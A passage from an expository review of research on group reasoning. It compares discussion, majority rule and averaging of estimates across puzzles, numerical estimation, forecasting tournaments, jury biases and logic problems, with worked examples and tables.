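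A sound argument survives retelling much better. In another experiment, 423 people formed chains of eight generations, and each generation read arguments written by members of the one before. The last generation's arguments were about as persuasive as the first's. People rebuilt the argument for themselves instead of repeating what they had read. Of the 26 people convinced only by a remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference, 18 still wrote out the full proof.

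At every step, however, the experimenters passed on only complete and correct arguments, so the chains don't show how far an argument would travel unaided. Claidière and colleagues explored that with a simulation, and its long-run result is roughly the solution of

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

where *p* is the share of people who end up with the correct argument, 0.1 is the share who find it alone, *N* is the number of arguments each person hears from the previous generation, and *T* is the chance that someone who hears a correct argument understands it well enough to repeat it. In one of their experiments, *T* was about 33% for a complete argument. With that value, 14% of people end up with the correct argument if each hears one, and 29% if each hears three. Hearing from several people helps because it raises the chance that at least one of them is right. The model also assumes that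 nobody who has the right answer ever loses it, which fits the zeros above but would fail if someone found a more persuasive wrong argument.

### When the more confident member wins

Other experiments on problems with demonstrable answers have found that confidence matters a great deal. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, had pairs work on tasks that included easy mathematical problems, where arguments ought to win. According to Trouche and colleagues, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, and so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. The more confident member's answer was thus adopted in 31 of the 36 pairs. Trouche and colleagues don't say how many of the less confident members in the 12 pairs were right, so some of those pairs may have had no correct answer to adopt.

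In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) studied similar problems and found that confident members were more often right, but that during discussion their confidence affected what people preferred more than their correctness did. A member who alone had the right answer but felt unsure of it often didn't speak up, so the others didn't hear the argument for it.

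They also examined when correct members showed others how to solve a problem. Correct minorities did so more than correct majorities, presumably because a majority can get its answer adopted without explaining it. Demonstrations were more common when the group aimed to help its members learn. A group can therefore answer correctly while some members never learn why the answer is right, which matters if they will later face such problems alone.

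By far the largest body of evidence comes from an online puzzle game that Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built and describe in *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (2017). Players explore street-level photographs of an unknown place and guess where on Earth it is. Each player first guesses alone and says how precise the guess is, from "could be anywhere" to knowing the region. The team then discusses the evidence and agrees on one location. About 5,800 players have taken part in nearly 12,600 team games.

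More than half of the players misjudged how precise their guesses were. More confident players had more influence on the team's answer, even when their guesses were no better than their teammates', and they proposed more ideas. Teams whose most accurate member was less confident than their least accurate one generally did worse than teams with equally accurate members whose confidence matched their accuracy. In one conversation, a player who had correctly guessed France, but claimed to be sure only of Europe, cited the well-kept mountain road as evidence. The teammates had guessed New Zealand and Nepal, and one of them soon moved the team's marker to New Zealand.

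Several features of the tasks can help explain why confidence sways members more than arguments do in some of these studies and less in others. In the geography game, players can no longer look around once the discussion starts, so they can't check whether the vegetation or the road signs fit a teammate's claim. A good road is some evidence for France, but it doesn't prove the answer the way adding $1.05 and $0.05 does. When members can't check a reason, it makes sense for them to give some weight to how sure the speaker is.

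Some members who have the right answer only guessed it. They tend to be unsure, and when they give in to more confident members who are wrong, it looks as though confidence mattered more than being right. Aramovich and Larson raised this problem themselves, and it is why Trouche and colleagues excluded people who couldn't justify a right answer.

The children with the right answer to the stamp problem, however, could reach it by adding up the payments and receipts, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they struggled to explain what was wrong with the other answer. Each purchase and resale makes a profit of €10, but buying back a stamp for €80 after selling it for €70 feels like a €10 loss that cancels the first gain. Undergraduates make this mistake less often when the problem involves two different objects (12% against 46%). This explanation came after the results, but it would be easy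 to test. If it is right, a lone solver should do better in groups that discuss the version with two objects. Johnson and Torcivia had found much the same difficulty in pairs of adults in 1967.

Sometimes members lack a concept that the right answer requires. In a study by Levin and Druyan (1993), discussion made children worse at a physics problem, and confident children persuaded others of wrong answers. The problem required knowing the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which thirteen-year-olds are unlikely to know. Trouche and colleagues point out that the wrong answer may therefore have had better arguments behind it, so it is not clear that confidence persuaded the others.

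They also chose their puzzles as an extreme case, where arguments had the best possible chance of changing minds. If confidence had decided the outcome even there, it would surely matter at least as much elsewhere. Because the puzzles favored arguments, the results show that people *can* judge an argument by its content and largely ignore the speaker's confidence, but not that groups usually do.

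### The argumentative theory of reasoning

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about what reasoning is for. Psychologists such as Jonathan Evans, Daniel Kahneman and Keith Stanovich have defended the usual view, that people reason to check and improve their own intuitions. Hugo Mercier, who worked on both the Trouche and the Claidière experiments, and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory in 2011. It holds that reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that convince other people and to evaluate the arguments they offer us.

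*Natural born arguers*, an article that applies the theory to teaching, first describes how people reason poorly when alone. They look mostly for reasons that support what they already think, which psychologists call myside bias, and they do little to check whether those reasons are good. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, people tend to conclude that the ball costs 10 cents. A moment's checking would reveal the mistake, yet only around 15% of people avoid it. More reasoning of this kind can even make someone more confident in the mistake. If reasoning evolved to correct individual beliefs, both habits are serious defects.

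One-sided or low-effort arguments do less harm in a discussion. Each person argues for one side and the others look for the weak points, so nobody has to build the best case for every position. A speaker can also begin with a low-effort argument and improve it only if somebody objects. This works only if listeners are more demanding with other people's reasons than speakers are with their own. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, restate two further conditions: members must disagree, and they must share an interest in finding the truth. In a group that already agrees, one-sided arguments go unchallenged and myside bias can lead to poor decisions.

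Critics often object that claims about what a mental ability evolved to do are "just so stories" that no experiment can test. *Natural born arguers* replies that asking about function has often led to discoveries in biology. For example, asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. That is a good reason to ask what reasoning is for, but it doesn't show that the answer is persuasion.

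A defender of the older view could also accept every result in this section. If one person solves a puzzle alone and explains it to four others, the group will improve whatever reasoning evolved for. The persistence of individual failures is better evidence for the theory. According to *Natural born arguers*, intelligent and open-minded people show myside bias too, paying people for correct answers makes no difference, and general training wears off quickly. But the article notes that teaching people to avoid particular errors, such as reading too much into small samples, has worked considerably better. Much of the evidence for failure also comes from puzzles that researchers picked because the first answer that comes to mind is misleading, so it may exaggerate how badly people reason about ordinary problems.

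Research going back to Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) more directly challenges the claim that people judge other people's arguments well. It found that people's evaluation of evidence depended heavily on what they already believed. Trouche and colleagues did not find this on the Linda puzzle, where people who were very sure of the wrong answer switched as readily as anyone else. They suggest that the argument was simple enough to produce an "aha" moment before readers had time to think of objections. Few political or scientific disputes depend on an argument that short, and Trouche and colleagues say the effect needs testing with other arguments and beliefs.

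People also have little at stake in whether Linda is married. Someone who has been completely confident in an answer for two minutes loses nothing by dropping it, unlike a scientist who has spent a career on a theory. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that well-supported scientific theories, even revolutionary ones, have often spread quickly, particularly in mathematics. That example fits the theory, but mathematicians have shared methods of proof and years to check one another's work, while a committee meeting for an hour has neither.

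Defenders of the theory could also use its conditions to explain away any failure. If a group follows a confident member into error, a defender can say afterwards that the problem wasn't demonstrable enough, or that the members didn't really disagree. To avoid this, before any group sees the problem, researchers would have to rate how easily people can check a solution and rebut the tempting wrong answer, and then predict where a lone solver will fail to persuade the group.

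## Numerical estimates: discussing compared with averaging

Anyone who has solved the Linda puzzle can prove the answer to the others, but group members can usually offer only partial reasons for a numerical estimate, such as the number of lifts in the Empire State Building. Most estimation tasks therefore lie toward the judgmental end of Laughlin's continuum. Estimates can also be averaged without any discussion, and the average of independent estimates is often more accurate than the typical individual estimate, a tendency that researchers call the wisdom of crowds. So even a discussion that improves every member's estimate may do no better than averaging.

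### The error of an average

One identity governs the comparison:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The identity follows from expanding each member's squared error. If *T* is the true value, *m* the mean and *x* one member's estimate, the member's error, x − T, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − T), and its square is (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². Averaging over all members removes the middle term, because the differences x − m add up to zero, and leaves the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

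Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 60, 90 and 180. They talk, and their estimates move to 80, 100 and 150.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 60, 90, 180 | 80, 100, 150 |
| Average | 110 | 110 |
| Average squared error | 2,700 | 967 |
| Variance | 2,600 | 867 |
| Squared error of the average | 100 | 100 |

All three people are now closer to the truth, but the mean of their estimates is still 110. The improvement comes entirely from the drop in variance. The result also depends on the type of average used, because the median, or middle estimate, moved from 90 to exactly 100.

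Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the identity before and after a discussion and subtract. The change in the average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. When people's estimates move closer together, variance falls, so the average individual error always improves more, or worsens less, than the group's error. It can even fall while the group's error rises. If the three people above had all settled on 150, their average squared error would have fallen from 2,700 to 2,500, even though the group's average would have gone from 10 too high to 50 too high. Only the person who first said 180 would have ended up closer to the truth, and the other two would have ended up further from it.

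Pilgrim and Becker also counted how many individuals improved, which is useful because an average can hide this. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, where a trial is one group answering one question. Estimates drew closer together in 90% of trials and spread out in 9%. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average had got worse. The exception was a set of networks in which everyone could see one central person's estimates. When the average got worse there, individual revisions did no better than chance. Pilgrim and Becker also report that the data fit their equation almost perfectly, but the equation is arithmetic and would fit any data, so the evidence is how often estimates converged and how many people improved.

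Even people who had been unusually accurate on other questions tended to gain. In theory, someone who knows more than the group should still listen to it a little. If the expert's errors are independent of the group's, the best weight to put on one's own estimate is

group's variance ÷ (own variance + group's variance)

where each variance measures how far that estimate tends to fall from the truth. An expert with a quarter of the group's variance should put 80% of the weight on their own estimate, and will still gain with any own weight between 60% and 100%.

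### Seeing other people's numbers without talking

The best-known warning about social influence is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, split into 12 sessions of 12, answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times in a closed cubicle and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between answers, students saw the group's average estimate, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing.

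Guesses on such questions are very uneven, so the ordinary mean is a poor summary. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first guesses was 2,644 because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms, so that a guess ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. This method gave an average of 132.

When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the error of the group's average fell too little to count as a clear improvement. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence had reduced diversity without making the group more accurate. By the identity, however, if variance falls and the group's error does not change, the average individual error must fall. Farrell reanalysed the same data in 2011 and confirmed that it had.

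Convergence can still mislead an outsider. If the three people in the worked example had moved to 105, 108 and 115, each would be closer to the truth than before, but the truth would lie outside their range. Someone who took the narrow range as a sign of precision would rule out the correct answer. In Zurich, the truth tended to end up nearer the edges of the range as the estimates converged, and the students grew more confident relative to those who saw no one else's estimates. A decision-maker who consults such a group gets more accurate individual estimates but is less able to judge how wrong they might be.

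Other researchers were surprised that the average did not improve. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015) cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. That work is part of research on the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own.

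Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement, and describes a larger one that Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants answered three times. Between rounds, those in networks of 40 saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, but couldn't talk to them. A control group simply answered again.

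In the 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43%. The average individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control group. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, and that of its median by 12%.

The mean improved because people who were more accurate to begin with changed their estimates less. Suppose everyone in the worked example moves halfway toward the average of 110. The estimates become 85, 100 and 145, and their average is still 110. If the person who said 90 keeps that estimate while the other two move, the average drops to about 107. Across the 59 estimates that the equal networks produced, Becker found that the more closely members' stubbornness was related to their accuracy, the more the mean improved (a correlation of 0.71).

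In 13 other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The spread fell just as much, but the mean did not reliably improve, because it closely followed the central person's first estimate (a correlation of 0.92). The mean improved when that estimate was on the same side of it as the truth and got worse otherwise. Even an inaccurate estimate could help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central guess of 120 pulls the mean toward the truth.

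Discussion tends to concentrate influence even when nobody has designed a network with central people, since some people talk more or persuade better. Pilgrim and Becker cite *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), by Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, as evidence of this. The concentration is harmless or useful if the influential people are accurate, but only up to a point. In the worked example, the most accurate member said 90. If everyone had adopted that estimate, the group would have gone from 10 too high to 10 too low. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They concluded that nobody can predict the effect from the network alone, because it depends on how unequal the influence is together with how the first estimates are distributed.

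### A few small groups against a large crowd

Discussion lets people explain where their numbers came from. In *Two to tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross), pairs who had to discuss their way to a joint estimate gained more accuracy than pairs who agreed by trading numbers, much as arguments helped more than copying on the Linda puzzle. People also gave too little weight to a partner's estimate, particularly when it was far from their own.

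*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest demonstration, an experiment on an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015. A speaker on stage asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and allowed 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to write down the answers, and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. Of 946 possible groups, 280 had complete data from all five members.

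The average of all 5,180 first estimates had 52% less error than individual estimates. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 first estimates from the complete groups. But after a minute of discussion, one group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten people's first estimates. Discussion therefore gave a committee deciding by itself no advantage over averaging.

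The two results fit together because averaging cancels only some kinds of error. If everyone tends to guess too low, adding more people doesn't help. For independent answers, the expected squared error of an average is

bias² + variance ÷ number of answers

where the bias is the distance between the typical answer and the truth. Navajas and colleagues found that groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates (p = 0.03, so the evidence for this step is fairly weak). Discussion also pulled different groups further apart. The following invented numbers, in which individuals have a bias of 10 and a variance of 900, and groups a bias of 6 and a variance of 250, reproduce the pattern:

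| Answers averaged | Error from bias | Error from variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 individuals | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| 1 group of five | 36 | 250 | 286 |
| 20 individuals | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| 4 groups of five | 36 | 62.5 | 98.5 |
| 5,180 individuals | 100 | 0.2 | 100.2 |

A single group's estimate is less biased than those of separate individuals, but too erratic for the lower bias to help. Averaging the estimates of four groups removes most of this variation. Averaging separate individuals' estimates can't match the resulting accuracy, however many people are included, because their shared bias remains.

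The same reasoning explains why it helps to draw on different groups. Individual errors fell by 31% after the discussion, and averaging people's revised estimates was on the whole more accurate than averaging the groups' agreed answers. Taking each revised estimate from a different group cut the error by another 26%. The average of just five such estimates was more accurate than the average of the entire audience's first estimates. On the four questions that were not discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%.

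How did the groups settle on a number? Navajas and colleagues first tested whether a simple formula could explain the answers. They applied seven rules to the first estimates, including the mean, the median, a confidence-weighted average and adopting the most confident person's estimate. The groups' real answers were more accurate than all seven. The team then repeated the experiment with 100 students in 20 groups and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much different procedures had contributed:

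| Procedure | Average rating on each of four questions |
|---|---|
| Sharing arguments and reasoning together | 7.4 to 8.0 |
| Following those who sounded most confident | 6.0 to 6.9 |
| Discarding estimates far from the mean | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| Averaging the estimates | 3.5 to 5.0 |

These are people's own accounts, and most people would rather say that they reasoned than that they followed someone loud. Confidence also came a fairly close second. Better evidence comes from a later project in online chat rooms, where researchers could read what the groups wrote. Stafford reports in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that groups did better the more they broke a question into parts instead of combining their first numbers, and that they could quickly learn to do so. The researchers called this Collective Fermi Estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. To estimate the goals scored at a football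 World Cup, for example, a group might multiply 64 matches by between two and three goals a match. Members can check each step even if nobody knows the total, which makes part of the task demonstrable.

Although the Buenos Aires audience was large, the main comparison rests on four questions. Its extremely small p-values come from drawing 1,000 samples from the same 280 groups, so they show that the result doesn't depend on which groups one picks, but not that it would hold for other questions. Groups with complete data may also have been unusually diligent. The replication reduces the concern about diligence, because the average of four of the student groups also beat the average of the whole audience on the same questions.

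### Discussion across a whole room

A single mistake can reach everyone in a large discussion, a danger that independent small groups avoid. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested whether crowds still benefit when discussion can spread across the room. At a science festival in 11 French towns, they seated 1,958 visitors in 33 groups, averaging about 59 people, with more than 200 in the largest. Each group got one problem. People first wrote down five answers in silence over about four minutes. They then talked with their immediate neighbours, at most eight people, and wrote down an answer every minute as they talked.

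Two of the problems were familiar puzzles, the Linda puzzle and a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a sweet and a baguette. Two others were factual questions from the Buenos Aires experiment, for which the table gives the average distance from the truth.

| Problem | Individuals before discussion | Individuals after discussion | Crowd's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda puzzle | 12% correct | 84% correct | Correct majority in every group |
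| Sweet and baguette | 41% correct | 91% correct | Correct majority in every group |
| Lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Off by 55 | Off by 48 | Average improved in all six groups |
| Goals at the 2010 World Cup (145) | Off by 96 | Off by 52 | Average improved in two groups and got worse in two |

On the two puzzles, only two of the 13 groups had a correct majority before the discussion, so an early vote would usually have given the wrong answer. A vote after ten minutes of discussion would always have given the right one. Mercier and Claidière take this as support for "truth wins". The result shows that right answers can spread through a crowd, but not that a single solver could have convinced everyone else, because an average-sized group in which 12% had solved the Linda puzzle would contain about seven solvers.

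On both factual questions individuals got closer to the truth, and they did so only once they began to talk. The identity explains why the crowd's average improved on one question and not the other. The change in individual error has two parts, the change in the group's error and the change in variance. Nearly everyone underestimated the number of lifts. The discussion moved people upward without narrowing the spread, so the individual improvement had to show up in the average as well. On the World Cup question, the extreme guesses moved inward while the average stayed about as far from the truth as before. Individuals improved a great deal, but an outsider could have had nearly all of that improvement by averaging their first answers. (Mercier and Claidière measured plain distances instead of squared ones, so the identity holds only approximately for their figures, but the logic is the same.)

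Individuals thus improved more on the question where discussion did not help the crowd. Anyone who judged the discussions by individual improvement would have picked the wrong one as the success.

Mercier and Claidière also argue that people changed their estimates because of reasons, not the pull of the majority. On the World Cup question, participants ended up 36 goals closer to the truth on average but only 0.1 goals closer to the group's initial average. That counts against simple convergence on the mean. But participants couldn't see the mean, which a few enormous guesses may have inflated. People who drifted toward a typical neighbour's guess might also have moved closer to the truth, so the figures don't settle whether arguments caused the improvement.

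### When discussion does better or worse than averaging

In all of these experiments, people wrote down an estimate before they heard anyone else's, and that order matters. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) compared the joint estimates of pairs with the average of two independent estimates. When partners had not first made their own estimates, discussion greatly reduced accuracy on every type of question, because the pairs considered too narrow a range of answers. Similarly, Minson and Mueller note that pairs who start talking straight away come to share perspectives, so their joint estimate doesn't combine two independent ones.

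On the selection task, by contrast, Moshman and Geil's groups did nearly as well when they began talking immediately, probably because someone can point out the flaw in a wrong choice of cards. But the first number mentioned in a conversation may be badly wrong without looking wrong, and a partner who hasn't yet thought of another number has little reason to move far from it.

When partners did estimate alone first, discussion beat averaging on questions where estimates could fall almost anywhere, because it helped people avoid or correct huge errors. It did about as well as averaging on questions with natural limits, such as percentages. The worked example shows why this is plausible. If a fourth person joins the three and guesses 3,000, the average jumps from 110 to more than 800. A partner who says "that can't be right" removes an error that would otherwise distort the average. On a percentage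 question, no guess can be off by more than 100 points, so discussion has less error to correct. A median would also have protected the group from the wild guess, so the mean is rather easy for discussion to beat on wide-ranging questions.

When people have already made their own estimates, the value of discussion also depends on whether those who know more are more confident. In a 2021 study by Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, groups made numerical estimates face to face. Groups in which confidence tracked accuracy poorly were less likely to benefit from talking and ended up with less accurate answers. In the worked example, suppose the most confident member gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each. The group settles on 102 if that member said 90, but on 138 if that member said 180, well above the 110 that averaging gives. Mellers and Silver told Knowledge at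 Wharton that the make-up of a team is critical for this reason. Misplaced confidence also hurt teams in the geography game.

### Teams that forecast world events

Forecasting tournaments give teams far more time and material than trivia questions, which leave little to discuss after a minute or two. In one tournament that ran for several years, research groups competed to produce the best forecasts of world events. Mellers and colleagues (2014) compared people who forecast alone in it with people who exchanged information and views in online teams. Teamwork improved both calibration (events that people call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't). Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, also found that teams were more accurate,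 and that teamwork combined with training reduced overconfidence from 3% to 1%.

Resnick, Roberts and colleagues examined whether teams did better only because better forecasters ended up on them. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off that decides who gets a treatment. These people should be almost equally good to begin with, so a later gap between them suggests that the treatment caused it. They found evidence that teamwork itself had an effect.

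A later analysis by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021), summarised on the blog Entropic Thoughts, breaks the benefit down. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Untrained individuals scored 0.21, trained individuals 0.19 and team members 0.14. The largest part of the teams' advantage came from less noise (random scatter in the forecasts), and smaller parts came from less bias and better use of information.

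Averaging independent forecasts would also remove noise, without any discussion. A better score for the typical team member is therefore not enough to show that a team beats a simple average of people who never talked, and neither were the individual gains on the World Cup question. Reducing bias and using information better are harder to achieve by averaging. Mellers and colleagues produced the best forecasts in the tournament, winning two years in a row, by having people work in teams and then combining their forecasts statistically.

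## How discussion spreads an error that most members share

Groups can solve the selection task even when nearly everyone starts out wrong, because a member who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Without such a proof, groups usually follow their majority, and then a common mistake becomes more common. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of making some mistake. A group of five that follows its majority makes it whenever three or more members do, which has probability

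10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Hogg and Tindale (2001), in *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, give the same figures for a plan that 60% of people prefer, which 68% of such groups would choose. Nobody in these groups has to say anything misleading. Counting heads is enough, and it has a stronger effect in larger groups:

| Individuals who err | Groups of five that err | Groups of eleven that err |
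|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

The same rule removes errors that only a minority makes, so it helps only if fewer than half of the members make the error before discussion. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, compare this with the American electoral college, where most states give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes. Bill Clinton's lead of 6 points over George Bush among voters became a lead of 37 points among electors.

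### Which biases grow in groups

Kerr and colleagues also collected the experiments that had compared individuals and groups on the same bias. They found fewer than 30, covering 15 biases:

| Effect of discussion | Biases |
|---|---|
| Larger in groups | Persisting with a plan because of money already spent; being swayed by a lawyer's spurious arguments; possibly, judging by a striking but uninformative detail |
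| Smaller in groups | Relying on information that no longer counts as evidence; hindsight (slightly); explaining behaviour by character and overlooking the situation; ignoring how most people behave in that situation; possibly, judging by whatever comes to mind easily |
| Mixed or unclear | Reacting to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss; preferences that change with the way of asking; using facts that jurors should ignore; letting one charge affect the verdict on another; neglecting how common something is; the conjunction error; overconfidence |

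Seven of the 15 biases had only one study each, so individual rows of this table could easily change. Groups can also look unbiased merely because there are fewer of them. An experiment with 120 people yields 120 individual answers but only 30 answers from groups of four, so a bias of the same size may be statistically significant for individuals but not for groups.

Kerr and colleagues argue that the results would vary even if every group followed the same rule. Suppose that news coverage which jurors ought to ignore raises the share who would convict by ten points. If the evidence is balanced and the share rises from 45% to 55%, the share of five-person groups in which a majority would convict rises from 41% to 59%, so the bias grows to 18 points. If the evidence is weak and the share of jurors rises from 5% to 15%, the share of groups rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, so the bias shrinks to less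 than three points.

In one of the most encouraging jury experiments, Kaplan and Miller (1978) showed mock jurors a trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of 12, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan argued that jurors know such things shouldn't count, so they talk about the evidence instead. But Kaplan and Miller had used one strong case and one weak one, and when the evidence clearly favours one side, a majority rule shrinks the bias whatever jurors talk about. Only Kaplan's explanation predicts that the bias will also shrink in a balanced case. Across the jury studies that Kerr and colleagues collected, the effect of legally irrelevant facts more often grew after deliberation than shrank,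 which makes Kaplan's explanation hard to accept as a general rule.

Groups don't have to follow majorities. Members could accommodate each other so much that every answer with at least one supporter had an equal chance of being chosen. In that case, only 53% of groups of five would make a mistake that 60% of individuals make. But there is little evidence that real groups decide this way, except on a few unusual tasks.

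### When the wrong answer is easier to defend

Majority rule treats right and wrong answers alike, but on some problems the wrong answer has an advantage because it fits what everyone in the group already believes. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, call such a common belief, norm or way of thinking a shared task representation. It works like the shared system of concepts in Laughlin and Ellis's first condition for demonstrability, except that it can favour a wrong answer. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who all took for granted that everything revolves around the Earth, so Galileo could not prove his case to them by pointing to the moons of Jupiter.

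The conjunction error, a more ordinary case, is judging that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Someone may think, for instance, that a firm is more likely to lose its biggest customer and cut jobs than to cut jobs. That can't be right, because a firm that does both has cut jobs. But the longer version makes a better story because it gives a reason for the job cuts, and when one member tells it, the others will find it plausible too.

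Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins tested this in 1990 with groups of four whose members had first answered alone. Kerr and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Members who had avoided the error (of four) | Group answers | Share with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 37% |
| 3 | 65 | 58% |
| 2 | 166 | 69% |
| 1 | 189 | 73% |
| 0 | 131 | 90% |

When one member was wrong and the other three were right, the group gave the wrong answer more than half the time, but when only one member was right, the group gave the right answer only 27% of the time. These figures imply that the error appeared in about 66% of individual answers and about 73% of group answers.

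The first row shows that even when all four members had avoided the error before discussion, more than a third of the groups still made it. Some of those members had probably put the two probabilities in the right order without knowing the rule, like the people who said "yes" to the Linda puzzle for a muddled reason, and so would have had no argument to defend their answer with. Part of the wrong answer's advantage may therefore come from how few people understood the right one. Tindale and Winget report that on conjunction problems that rarely mislead individuals, groups made fewer errors than individuals, and the wrong answer had no special advantage.

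Groups seem to exaggerate whichever way of thinking their members share. Hinsz, Tindale and Nagao (2008), in *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments*, studied how people combine a base rate (how common something is in general) with information about a specific case. When individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it more. When the information about the case came from an inaccurate source, individuals neglected that information instead, and groups neglected it even more.

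Jury studies give better evidence for shared representations, because researchers could vary the shared standard itself. When a jury is evenly split, the jurors who favour acquittal tend to win. MacCoun and Kerr found in 1988 that this happened only when the jury had been told to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors given that instruction have already agreed that a reasonable doubt is enough to acquit, so a juror can persuade the others by raising one.

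A shared belief can also help a minority. In *Asymmetrical Social Influence in Freely Interacting Groups Discussing the Death Penalty*, Smith, Dykema-Engblade and colleagues (2000) studied students at a university where, according to Hogg and Tindale, 80% to 85% supported the death penalty but many also had strong Christian convictions. Minorities who opposed the death penalty had more influence than minorities who supported it. The opponents succeeded when they used religious arguments and had little or no effect otherwise. Anyone who wants to correct a group's mistake may therefore do better to start from another belief the group shares than to attack the mistake directly.

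Groups can also unlearn a shared bias if they find out how their decisions turned out. In a 1989 experiment that Tindale and Winget describe, practice rounds had made people too reluctant to promote junior managers. A minority who opposed a promotion could defeat a majority who favoured it. When participants learnt the right answer after every decision, groups quickly became less reluctant and did much better than individuals. Without feedback, neither groups nor individuals improved much.

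### Logic problems about abortion

Syllogisms have right answers that a group member can in principle prove, but people may not want to follow a proof to a conclusion they dislike. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi compare their earlier experiment on factual syllogisms with a new one involving 111 Argentinian psychology students. The new syllogisms had the same logical forms, but their conclusions were for or against abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020 after a heated debate. The students worked in 25 groups of three to five and went through the same three rounds as before. They got 67% right alone, 77% in groups and 73% afterwards.

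Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" described the groups best on factual content and "majority wins" on abortion. They suggest that members may have tried to convince each other of their political position instead of the logical answer, though they call this "highly speculative". If they are right, demonstrability depends on the people as well as the problem. The proof was as available on abortion as on factual content, but people who care about the conclusion may be less willing to recognise it (the third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions) or to present it (the fourth).

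The evidence for the switch is weak, however, because the two studies seem to use different counting methods. On factual content, the 79% of group answers that fitted "truth wins" were all the correct ones that at least one member had given alone. For the abortion syllogisms, Massolo and Traversi report that "truth wins" fitted only 21% of the correct group answers, yet at least one member had been right beforehand in 148 of those 153. By the first method, "truth wins" would fit all 148, or 74% of all 200 group answers, barely less than the 79% on factual content. Lone correct members prevailed more often on abortion, in 7 of 17 cases against 3 of 11 on factual content.

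The results for each type of syllogism don't fit the political explanation well either:

| Syllogism | Correct alone | Correct in groups | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, conclusion the student agreed with | 66% | 92% | 86% |
| Valid, conclusion the student disagreed with | 65% | 75% | 78% |
| Invalid, conclusion the student agreed with | 62% | 75% | 65% |
| Invalid, conclusion the student disagreed with | 77% | 65% | 61% |

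Groups became less willing to accept bad arguments for their own side and more willing to accept bad arguments against it, the opposite of what we would expect if members had been pushing their side. Groups did improve most on valid arguments for conclusions they liked, which is consistent with members pushing their side, but each row rests on only two syllogisms. 92% of the students supported abortion rights and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponent, so members seldom had anyone to disagree with.

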